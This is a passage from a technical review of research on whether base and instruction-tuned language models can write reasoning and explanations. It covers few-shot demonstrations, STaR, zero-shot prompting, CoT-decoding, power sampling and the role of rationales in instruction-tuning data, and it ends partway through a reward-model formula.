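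GPT-3 gave the right answer less often than the 2.8-billion-parameter models on three of the four tasks. On e-SNLI it scored 65.4% and T5 87.4%. Yet raters found GPT-3's explanations of its correct answers more plausible on every task, though only barely on e-SNLI. Evidently, a model can be worse than another at labelling but better at explaining. But this GPT-3 was an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so its score doesn't show what a base model can do. It also saw 28 to 45 demonstrations in its prompt, whereas the other models were trained on 48 examples. On ECQA, the raters agreed about GPT-3's explanations little more often than chance would predict.

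### Better examples, better explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared crowd workers with a version of GPT-3 that had no instruction tuning, so their study comes closer to testing a base model. However, GPT-3 only had to justify an answer it was given. In one item, the premise is that a dog carries an object in the snow, and the hypothesis is that a dog is asleep in its dog house. Given the label "false", GPT-3 wrote, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep."

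GPT-3 nearly tied with ECQA's annotators only after Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote the examples in its prompt themselves. They had first used the annotators' explanations as examples, and raters then preferred the annotators' explanations to GPT-3's by 52.7% to 34.4% on ECQA and by 63.6% to 24.8% on e-SNLI. When raters compared GPT-3's ECQA explanations from the two kinds of prompt, they preferred those from the researchers' prompts by 74.7% to 15.9%.

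The examples in the prompt seem more likely to have set the style and standard of GPT-3's explanations than to have taught it to explain better, because the same weights produced both sets of explanations and each prompt contained at most 24 examples. With CoS-E's explanations in the prompt, GPT-3 even reproduced the dataset's stray line about rivers and valleys, including the spelling mistake. Carelessly written examples can therefore hide a model's ability to explain. This may account for part of GPT-3's deficit on FEB, where the examples came from the datasets.

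Raters gave GPT-3's explanations high marks for grammar, generality and factual accuracy, but low marks for adding information. On a scale from −1 to 1, its explanations for CommonsenseQA averaged 0.1 for new information, compared with 0.6 for those in ECQA. Its explanations for SNLI averaged −0.1 for supporting the label. The three raters unanimously accepted only 46.3% of its explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% for SNLI.

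Wiegreffe and colleagues then sampled four more explanations for each item. These were individually worse, but at least one of the five satisfied all three raters for 79.5% of CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of SNLI items. Part of the increase may be luck, because lenient raters had five chances to agree. Even so, GPT-3 could often produce an acceptable explanation that was not its most likely output, so a single poor explanation is weak evidence that a model cannot explain.

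GPT-3 could also give competitive justifications for the correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly, so a model can evidently defend an answer it would not have chosen.

### Eight worked solutions

Wei and colleagues studied reasoning written before the answer, mostly in mathematics. They wrote eight worked solutions to word problems and used them for four of their five mathematical test sets. For the fifth, which was multiple choice, they took four solutions from its training data.

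The benefit of worked solutions depended heavily on model size. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower when prompts contained worked solutions than when they contained only answers. These models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The version with 540 billion parameters converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8.

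Both versions had the same worked solutions in their prompts, so the difference must have come from what was already in their weights. Small models also failed when the demonstrations showed every step. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Only models of around 100 billion parameters could do this reliably for new names. The largest models could also extend the procedure from two-word names to names of three and four words, though less accurately.

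To find out which part of the worked solutions helped, Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other material:

- With only an equation before the answer, models gained little on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take several steps. They did gain on problems that take one or two steps.
- With a row of dots as long as the equation, models scored about the same as with no reasoning. Extra tokens alone therefore did not produce the improvement.

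Reasoning placed after the answer did not help either, so the models seem to have used the content of the steps they wrote. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two.

The wording of the demonstrations mattered less. Three of the researchers wrote separate sets of reasoning for the same problems, and they also tried solutions that crowd workers had written for GSM8K. Every set beat prompts without reasoning by a wide margin, as we would expect if demonstrations mainly bring out an existing ability. But there were exceptions. When the task was to track coin flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one researcher's demonstrations and 71.4% with another's. When it was to reverse a list of five items, two researchers failed to write demonstrations that worked, while the model solved the task perfectly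 with a third researcher's demonstration. So for some tasks, a demonstration has to contain the right procedure, or at least the right cue for it.

### Demonstrations with faulty reasoning

If models learn how to reason from demonstrations, bad reasoning in the demonstrations should make their answers worse. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by rewriting the worked solutions so that the steps no longer led logically to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39.

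The invalid solution is still about Leah's chocolates, each step builds on the one before, and the final answer is correct. In other versions, the researchers removed these features by shuffling the numbers and wording of valid solutions so that the steps were out of order, or by replacing both with unrelated material. With unrelated material, the reasoning after Leah's problem was about the length of Patricia's hair. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 800 GSM8K problems.

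| Reasoning in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid, but relevant and in order | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

With invalid reasoning in its demonstrations, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of the score it reached with valid reasoning. This slightly overstates the effect of invalid reasoning, because the model could solve 15.4% of the problems from demonstrations with no reasoning. Above that baseline, invalid reasoning produced 73% of the gain that valid reasoning did. The share was similar for PaLM (76%) and for text-davinci-002 on factual questions that require combining two facts.

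The models did not copy the faulty logic in the demonstrations. When text-davinci-002 reached the right answer after seeing invalid reasoning, its own reasoning was almost always valid. Exactly one of the two prompts led to the right answer on 196 problems, and on 62 of those it was the prompt with invalid reasoning.

These results rule out the idea that models benefit mainly by learning valid inference from the demonstrations, so the models must already have been able to do most of the reasoning. The ability doesn't depend on instruction tuning, since PaLM had none. But pre-training a very large model is not always enough. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 gained little even from valid worked solutions.

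Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM whose instruction tuning included written reasoning for both kinds of task. Its accuracy was about 64% with any demonstrations that contained reasoning, even reasoning about Patricia's hair, but 21.8% with demonstrations that contained only answers. For this model, the demonstrations did little more than turn written reasoning on or off.

For the other models, demonstrations did more than that. text-davinci-002 scored nine points higher with valid reasoning than with invalid reasoning, and irrelevant reasoning was worse than none. The researchers had changed the numbers in the irrelevant demonstrations, which also made the final answers wrong, so that comparison mixes two effects. But relevance mattered even when the numbers and the answer stayed correct, since changing only the wording to an unrelated story lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 48.5% to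 32.8%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations mainly specify what the output should look like. They caution that the models had probably acquired much of the necessary skill in pre-training, and that less familiar tasks would better test learning from examples. Their experiments also concern reasoning before an answer, so we cannot infer from them how a model would respond to faulty explanations of judgements.

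### From a few wrong examples to forty

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, gave newer base models demonstrations from the wrong task. Before a GSM8K problem, the prompt might contain worked examples about sports or coin flips. The models still did arithmetic, but they picked up the examples' style, including connecting words such as "so" and "therefore". Some of these prompts led to nearly the same accuracy as mathematical demonstrations, and clearly higher accuracy than a bare instruction to think step by step.

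Irrelevant reasoning did harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but there the reasoning did not fit the question directly above it. An example about sports contains sensible reasoning about a sports question. The likely explanation for the apparent conflict is that demonstrations need to show reasoning that addresses its own question, and that the subject matters much less.

Yang, Yang and colleagues also varied the number of faulty demonstrations. In some they changed the final answer, and in others they corrupted the reasoning, for example by swapping plus and minus signs. Accuracy barely changed with four or five faulty demonstrations, but with 40 it fell by about half on GSM8K and on a task about working out dates.

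On the coin-flip task, where the answer is always "yes" or "no", the researchers reversed the answers in the demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, a model with 8 billion parameters began to reverse its own answers. It had learned this rule from the prompt, since general text gives no reason to answer such questions backwards. Enough demonstrations can therefore teach a model a simple rule. The drop on GSM8K, by contrast, shows that wrong examples can override an ability, but not that correct ones can create it.

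By 2025, many instruction-tuned models no longer needed demonstrations for school mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations on GSM8K came from the scoring software. The software took the last number in the output as the answer, so it could miss answers in a LaTeX box, which models often used when given no demonstrations. After the researchers corrected this, strong recent models such as Qwen2.5 generally did at least as well without demonstrations as with them. Replacing half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to the largest Qwen2.5 model.

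Every prompt in this study included an instruction to reason step by step, so the models' reasoning was not entirely spontaneous. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B, and the smallest recent ones, still became more accurate with demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models were trained on so much worked reasoning, during pre-training and afterwards, that a few more examples add nothing. If they are right, newer models need fewer rationales in the prompt partly because their training data contained more of them.

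### Turning ten rationales into thousands

A model can also write such training data itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with ten questions from CommonsenseQA, each with a written rationale. They had adapted the rationales from Wei and colleagues' prompts. For the other 9,741 training questions they had only the correct answers. Their model was GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats five steps:

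1. The model sees the ten examples and a new question, and writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. The researchers keep the rationale if the answer is correct.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt as a hint. The researchers keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer, and delete the hint from the stored example.
4. They train the original GPT-J on all the rationales they have kept.
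5. They use the newly trained model to write the next set of rationales, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

In one of the examples with a hint, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. According to the rationale, the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense.

The process started with ten human rationales, and the final model trained on about 8,400, covering 86.7% of the questions. About 830 of these came from hints. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. The researchers used a separate set of worked examples for GSM8K.

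| GPT-J's prompt or training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Demonstrations with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Training on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was about 30 times larger and trained only on answers. On GSM8K, the gains were small in absolute terms, and hints added almost nothing.

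STaR does change the weights, so it goes beyond elicitation. Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If r̂ and ŷ are the model's rationale and answer for a question x whose correct answer is y, the gradient of the expected reward J is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

where the sum runs over the questions. The term 1(ŷ = y) is zero whenever the answer is wrong, so only rationales that led to correct answers affect the training. Step 2 has the same effect. Later methods apply reinforcement learning to answers directly, without a starting set of rationales.

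With a hint, the model draws a rationale from p(r | x, y) instead of p(r | x), as it would when justifying an answer it has already given. Deleting the hint turns this justification into an example of reasoning that leads to an answer. The model therefore learns to produce, before answering, the kind of text it could originally write only when it knew the answer.

Hints can help a model with problems it cannot yet solve. GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit addition problems when prompted with worked examples, but 32% after one round of training with hints. After 16 rounds, its accuracy at adding numbers of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without written steps.

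Raters compared rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both after STaR training and from demonstrations alone. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationales above those written from demonstrations alone, and 74% more likely to prefer them to human ones. However, the human rationales came from CoS-E, and Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that their model explains as well as people do.

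The method's main weakness is that it checks only the answer. Some rationales that passed were circular, stating that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it, without explaining why. A random guess on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time, however bad the rationale. On a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a post is offensive, half of the bad rationales would pass by chance. Sampling more varied rationales made this worse, because more of them reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

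*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes STaR as a way of building synthetic rationales "through sampling and verification". Researchers still use STaR as a point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026), for example, notes that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

STaR also needs a model that already does better than chance with a few worked examples. When Zelikman and colleagues tried STaR on GPT-2, an earlier and smaller OpenAI model, the method failed even on addition.

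## Getting explanations from a base model without any examples

Demonstrations contain rationales that someone wrote, and even a faulty rationale shows the model that reasoning should come before the answer. Some researchers have replaced the demonstrations with a single sentence, and others have removed that sentence too. Nearly all of this work concerns reasoning written before an answer, mostly in mathematics.

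### One sentence instead of worked solutions

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the worked solutions with "Let's think step by step". Their method runs the model twice:

1. The prompt gives the question after "Q:" and then "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues from there, picking the likeliest token each time, and so writes a rationale.
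2. The researchers add that rationale to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and software takes the first number as the answer.

The worked solutions had also shown the model a standard way to end its answer, and the second pass replaces that ending. For comparison, the researchers put an answer phrase directly after the question, so the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

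The sentence comes after "A:", so it begins the model's response. This is called prefilling, and it suits base models because they will continue almost any text.

With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked solutions raised accuracy to 93.0% and 48.7%, so the sentence produced about four fifths of their improvement on each benchmark.

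Other openings worked about as well if they suggested that a worked answer would follow. "First," gave 77.3% accuracy on MultiArith, but the shorter "Let's think" gave 57.5%. A remark about a good restaurant gave 17.5% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, no better than having the model answer at once.

Kojima and colleagues read 50 responses with correct answers and found the reasoning sound in 94% of them. In some responses with wrong answers, the model had reached the right answer but kept going. In one problem, adult meals cost $5, children eat free, and a group of 15 includes 8 children. The model worked out that the seven adult meals cost $35, but then added 8 for the children and answered 43.

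### How many of these were base models?

Eleven of the 17 models in the study were base models, but the best-known results come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already instruction-tuned. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest models.

| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Test | Answer at once | "Let's think step by step" | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | No | MultiArith | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
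| text-davinci-001 | Yes | MultiArith | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | No | GSM8K | 12.5 | 43.0 | 56.9 |

For GPT-3, the result is much weaker than the headline figure suggests. The sentence raised the base model's score only to 19.0%, and worked solutions helped more than twice as much. With text-davinci-001, the sentence worked better than the solutions. Instruction tuning may have made the model more likely to reason without examples, but OpenAI had not published the sizes of the instruction-tuned models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

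PaLM provides better evidence about pre-training. It had no instruction tuning, yet with the prompt "Let's think step by step" it reached about three quarters of its score with worked solutions. Smaller base models gained little or nothing. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 7.0% to 10.5% on GSM8K, and GPT-J fell slightly on MultiArith, from 2.7% to 2.5%. So the largest base models could produce useful reasoning without demonstrations, which is a narrower result than the one usually quoted.

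These results don't show where the models learned to reason. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that details of the training data were not public. They argue that the models are unlikely to have simply memorised answers, because the same sentence helped on very different tasks. That seems right, but a model could still have learned from many worked solutions in its training text without memorising the answers to these problems.

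The sentence has much less effect on later models. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) reports no significant improvement from it, and the largest average gain was 2.78 percentage points. The newest models in that study seemed to reason step by step by default, so their answers already contained reasoning without the sentence. The study therefore provides little evidence about base models.

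### Ten ways to begin an answer

"Let's think step by step" is still a hint from a person about how to answer. Wang and Zhou (2024) left it out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. Their prompt contained only "Q:", the question, and "A:" on a new line. They kept the two labels because a base model might otherwise continue the question instead of answering it.

Under greedy decoding, a base model usually begins with the answer. Wang and Zhou's method, CoT-decoding, changes only the first token:

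1. It takes the ten likeliest first tokens, not just the top one.
2. From each of them, the model continues greedily, which gives ten complete responses.
3. It selects the response whose final answer the model generated most confidently.

The measure of confidence is

Δ = (1/n) Σ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)]

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the final answer. At each position t, p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the likeliest and second-likeliest tokens, given everything before them. Suppose the answer is "60", in two tokens, and the likeliest token leads the runner-up by 0.02 for the "6" and by 0.10 for the "0". Then Δ is 0.06, and the model could easily have written another number.

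In one GSM8K problem, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. The greedy response from the base version of Google's PaLM-2 Large was "$60.00", with Δ = 0.029. The second and third responses also gave 60 without any reasoning. The tenth began "We can calculate" and reached the correct answer of $64 by subtracting $16, which is 40% of the price of eight glasses, from the full price of $80. Its Δ was 0.994.

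A majority vote would have failed here because 60 was the most common answer. Δ identifies the reasoned response because the text before the answer already determines the answer. p(y | x) is spread across several numbers, whereas p(y | x, r) is almost entirely on 64 once r contains the calculation.

But a high Δ doesn't mean that the reasoning is correct, or even that there is any. Given a problem about apples, the open base model Mistral-7B produced one response that only repeated the question but still scored 0.722. The software had probably mistaken a number copied from the question for the answer. For this reason, Wang and Zhou filtered out responses that ended in a question mark.

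They read the ten responses to each of the first 100 GSM8K questions, and the most confident response contained reasoning for 88% of the questions. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from PaLM-2 Large under this way of choosing a response and others. The second test asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

| Response chosen | First 100 GSM8K questions | Even or odd birth year |
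|---|---|---|
| Greedy response | 44 | 57 |
| Most probable of the ten | 37 | 55 |
| Most probable per token | 51 | 57 |
| Highest Δ | 72 | 95 |

Choosing the most probable response gave worse results than greedy decoding. Each token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so a bare "$60.00" has a large advantage over several sentences of calculation. Normalising by length helped on GSM8K, but accuracy stayed far below what Δ achieved.

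### How close this comes to instruction tuning

On the full GSM8K test, CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 34.8% to 63.2%, compared with 67.8% for its instruction-tuned version. Mistral-7B's score rose from 9.9% to 25.1%, and its instruction-tuned version scored 31.2%.

For both models, changing the first token closed most of the gap with the instruction-tuned version. Wang and Zhou note that this kind of instruction tuning included a lot of written reasoning. Their results suggest that, on school mathematics, it mostly made the model more likely to produce reasoning it was already capable of. Reasoned responses from instruction-tuned models were also usually among the first few of the ten, so checking the rest helped less.

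The comparison somewhat favours CoT-decoding, because it generates ten responses and picks one. Mistral's instruction-tuned version scored 38.2% when it also picked from ten responses.

The prompt "Let's think step by step" also remained useful. With only one response per question, it took PaLM-2 Large to 75.1%, well above the 63.2% reached with CoT-decoding. With Mistral-7B, CoT-decoding did better, reaching 25.1% compared with 17.5% for the prompt. The larger base model could evidently reason better than its ten openings showed, and its result is stronger evidence for the prompt's effect on base models than the original results with GPT-3.

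### Rare responses and harder tasks

Random sampling from these base models seldom produces the reasoned responses, because it mostly picks first tokens that lead straight to an answer. Wang and Zhou drew ten random responses to each GSM8K question and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 12.9% for Mistral-7B and 40.6% for PaLM-2 Large, only slightly above greedy decoding. A single response from Mistral at a moderate sampling temperature was right 7.5% of the time, less often than the greedy response.

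CoT-decoding is therefore evidence that a base model can reason without examples, but not that it normally does. How the response starts matters a great deal. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), fixing only the first two tokens raised the Olmo 3 base model's score on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%.

On artificial puzzles, good reasoning was harder to find among the ten responses. In puzzles where two people might flip a coin, CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four people, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. On the hardest set of arithmetic expressions, it rose from 0% to 16%.

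In these cases the model often wrote out steps, but they were wrong. It lost track of which side of the coin was up, or calculated from left to right and ignored the order of operations. According to Wang and Zhou, PaLM-2 could find correct reasoning for problems that took one or two steps but struggled with three or more. For harder tasks, they think demonstrations do teach the model a procedure, such as recording the state of the puzzle after each step.

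They suggest that reasoning is easier to find for tasks that are common in pre-training text. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the difficulty of the tasks. The models' pre-training data was not public, so they couldn't count how often similar problems occurred in it. Long puzzles may also be hard simply because they have more steps where a mistake can occur.

### Sampling whole solutions

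CoT-decoding changes only the beginning of a response. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead changed how likely each complete response is to be chosen. If a model gives a response s the probability p(s), they aim to sample from

p_α(s) = p(s)^α / Z

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. They mostly used α = 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is called *power sampling*.

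It differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of the next token without looking further ahead. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the possible responses "ab", "ba" and "bb" have weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. With α = 2, the two methods weigh the first token as follows:

- Low temperature adds up the weights and then squares them, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for "a" and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25 for "b".
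- Power sampling squares the weights and then adds them up, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for "a" and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for "b".

Low temperature therefore favours "b", while power sampling favours "a", which leads to the most likely complete response. In a mathematical problem, power sampling could steer the model away from a first step that has many possible continuations, none of them very likely.

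Calculating Z would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard procedure. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The procedure then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version depending mainly on the probability the model assigns it. It does this ten times before the model adds the next block. For a typical solution, the model generates almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

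The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column shows their accuracy after reinforcement learning on similar problems.

| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on these problems and outperformed it on a programming test. Karan and Du also count Phi-3.5-mini-instruct among their base models, but its developers had instruction-tuned it, so it provides no evidence about pre-training alone.

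The Qwen results show that a base model can solve many more problems than ordinary sampling suggests. They are less informative about whether it explains itself without help, because the mathematics prompts asked the model to "reason step by step". Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote 600 tokens per response on average under ordinary sampling, compared with 679 under power sampling. The model was writing out its reasoning in both cases, and power sampling mainly selected better reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which describes a method up to ten times faster, has the same limitation because it used the same prompt templates for the Qwen models.

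The instruction probably also explains why likely responses were good here but poor in Wang and Zhou's experiment. The most likely response to a bare "A:" is often just a number, whereas most responses to a request for steps contain reasoning, and their likelihood can help to separate sound solutions from confused ones. Without the request, power sampling might well favour "$60.00" over a correct calculation of what Kylar's glasses cost.

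*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that existing methods of power sampling don't reach their target distribution, and that much simpler methods give similar results. On MATH500, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% with low temperature alone, and 70.6% with a later version of power sampling. It scored 70.0% with a simpler method, in which the model generated 16 responses in parallel at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, only copies of the four likeliest were kept.

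Talwar and colleagues also trained the model to match the power distribution more closely, and its responses became too short to be useful. Existing methods seem to avoid this problem because they only approximate the distribution. The finding shows that the improvement comes from choosing likely responses, and that likelihood is a useful guide only while responses are long enough to contain reasoning. It doesn't undermine the evidence that the base model can reason, since the simpler methods used the same weights and no rewards.

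Sharpening can also hide reasoning that a model is able to produce. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling could raise the total probability of correct solutions but worsen the results of methods that combine several responses. Power sampling concentrated probability on a few dominant lines of reasoning and suppressed moderately likely ones.

### Explaining judgements

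Few researchers have tested whether a base model can explain a classification or a commonsense judgement without examples. Studies that compare base models with chat models usually give examples only to the base models. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) had three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 explain their answers to items from CoS-E, e-SNLI and ComVE. They gave the base versions three demonstrations and the chat versions none.

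Giving base models demonstrations is a sensible way to get comparable output, but it doesn't show what they would have written without them. The demonstrations do affect the result. Siegel and colleagues found that base models' explanations were very similar in length to the human explanations in their prompts, and consider this a sign of imitation. Chat models' explanations were longer than the human ones for e-SNLI and ComVE, and shorter for ECQA.

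An easy direct test would be to end a prompt with the hamburger question and "have fun because", then ask people to rate how a base model continues it.

Kojima and colleagues tested commonsense questions without examples, but they used the instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002. On CommonsenseQA, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, even though much of the reasoning made sense. For example, when asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house" instead of the correct choice, "child's room".

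On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, the sentence did not improve accuracy when the researchers changed the phrase that asked for the answer. The model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. With the original phrase, it scored 12.7% without the sentence and 54.8% with it, but 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that many responses contained no usable "yes" or "no".

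Wang and Zhou's experiments come closest to the missing test. When they asked PaLM-2 Large whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, its greedy response was that the year was odd. The fourth response was "1964, an even year", which gives the fact that decides the question. This is a very simple explanation, and an unusual one, because stating the reason first makes the answer almost automatic.

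In another of their tasks, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Neymar took a backhand shot in the Stanley Cup." The greedy response was just "No." Another response was "Neymar is a soccer player, and the Stanley Cup is a hockey tournament."

That explanation is coherent, and the prompt contained neither examples nor a request to explain, which suggests that a base model can sometimes explain a judgement without seeing example explanations. But it is a single case that Wang and Zhou chose as an illustration, and they had no raters judge such explanations. CoT-decoding did not improve accuracy on the whole task, which was 58.8% with greedy decoding and 58.0% with the most confident response. Some of the other responses explained very little, such as "Sure, if he's playing hockey" for a sentence about a baseball player earning a trip to the penalty box.

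## What instruction tuning contributes

Under greedy decoding, the base version of PaLM-2 responded to the sentence about Neymar's backhand shot with only "No." A chatbot would usually give its reason too. Instruction tuning is one of the main differences between a base model and a chatbot, and developers have often included rationales in the tuning data, some of which people wrote for particular datasets. A chatbot tuned on such rationales meets only the weakest condition for explaining without annotated rationales.

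### Human rationales in the Flan Collection

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google turned existing datasets into more than 1,800 tasks, with about 15 million examples of instructions and desired responses. Chung, Hou and colleagues (*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, 2022) had already used this data to train Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5.

Most of the responses are short answers. One part of the collection, however, contains rationales from nine datasets, and people wrote the rationales in all nine:

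- e-SNLI, ECQA, CREAK and Sense-Making explain judgements, such as why a claim is false or a sentence makes no sense.
- GSM8K and AQuA give worked solutions to mathematical problems.
- StrategyQA, QASC and QED give the facts or steps that lead to the answer to a question.

CoS-E is not one of the nine, but it appears elsewhere in the collection, and some of its instructions ask for the annotator's explanation.

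Longpre and colleagues also reversed many tasks. For the rationale datasets, they used every arrangement of question, answer and explanation, so some examples give the model a question with its answer and train it directly to write an explanation justifying that answer.

To measure what each ingredient contributed, they trained a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 on the whole collection, then retrained it without each ingredient in turn. The table shows accuracy in per cent with no solved examples in the prompt. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult tasks that the collection leaves out. The last column is the average for five tests of mathematical and commonsense reasoning whose prompts ask for step-by-step explanations.

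| Training data | BBH, answer at once | BBH, reasoning first | Five reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 26.2 | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| Without the rationale datasets | 18.2 | 18.2 | 28.8 |
| Without reversed tasks | 18.4 | 15.7 | 32.2 |
| Without balancing the sources | 15.1 | 13.8 | 32.3 |

The model trained on the whole collection scored 7.7 points higher on BBH when it reasoned before answering, while the model trained without the rationale datasets gained nothing. The contrast was larger with solved examples in the prompt, where reasoning first lowered the score from 30.0% to 12.0% for the model without rationale training and from 39.3% to 35.2% for the fully trained model.

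The BBH scores don't isolate the effect of the rationales, though. Leaving the sources unbalanced lowered the scores even more when the prompt had no examples, although that model still trained on the rationales. In a second, more specific experiment, Longpre and colleagues gave every source equal weight and removed one at a time. Removing the rationale datasets cut the average on the five reasoning tests from 41.4% to 29.1%, whereas removing any other source left it between 38.6% and 43.4%.

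Part of that drop probably comes from less practice on the tested tasks. Two of the rationale datasets, GSM8K and StrategyQA, are also among the five tests, and ECQA explains answers to questions from a third test, CommonsenseQA. The scores also measure only whether answers are correct, so they show that annotated rationales helped a small model benefit from reasoning before an answer, but not that the rationales improved its explanations of judgements.

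### What this implies for PaLM

Both models in each of these comparisons had been tuned, and tuning on short answers may itself do harm. Chung and colleagues found that training PaLM only on tasks without rationales made it worse at step-by-step reasoning, and that including the nine rationale datasets prevented this. So part of the rationales' effect was to preserve an ability that the base model already had.

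However, the base model's ability was uneven. On BBH, telling the base PaLM to think step by step did not produce reasoning that helped it solve the tasks, while the same instruction improved Flan-PaLM's results. Kojima and colleagues had found that the phrase greatly improved results on GSM8K, but Chung and colleagues note that the earlier successes with the base PaLM were all on mathematical word problems.

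The base PaLM's success in school mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that pre-training gives models a general ability to reason or explain on request. Flan-PaLM's results can't strengthen that evidence, because it was trained on human rationales for both mathematics and judgements.

### People paid to write and rank responses

Explanations can also enter the tuning data when nobody sets out to collect them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT. The contractors wrote example responses for about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing responses for 33,000. In the ranking data, almost half the prompts were requests to generate text, 12.4% were open-ended questions and 3.5% were classification tasks.

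Contractors who write good answers to general questions may include reasons because it is helpful to do so. Those reasons are human-written training data, although no dataset labels them as rationales. Ouyang and colleagues did not count them, so their study makes it plausible that models learn to explain from these reasons but does not show how much they contributed.

The rankings work differently. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score R. For each pair of ranked responses, training minimised

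L = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

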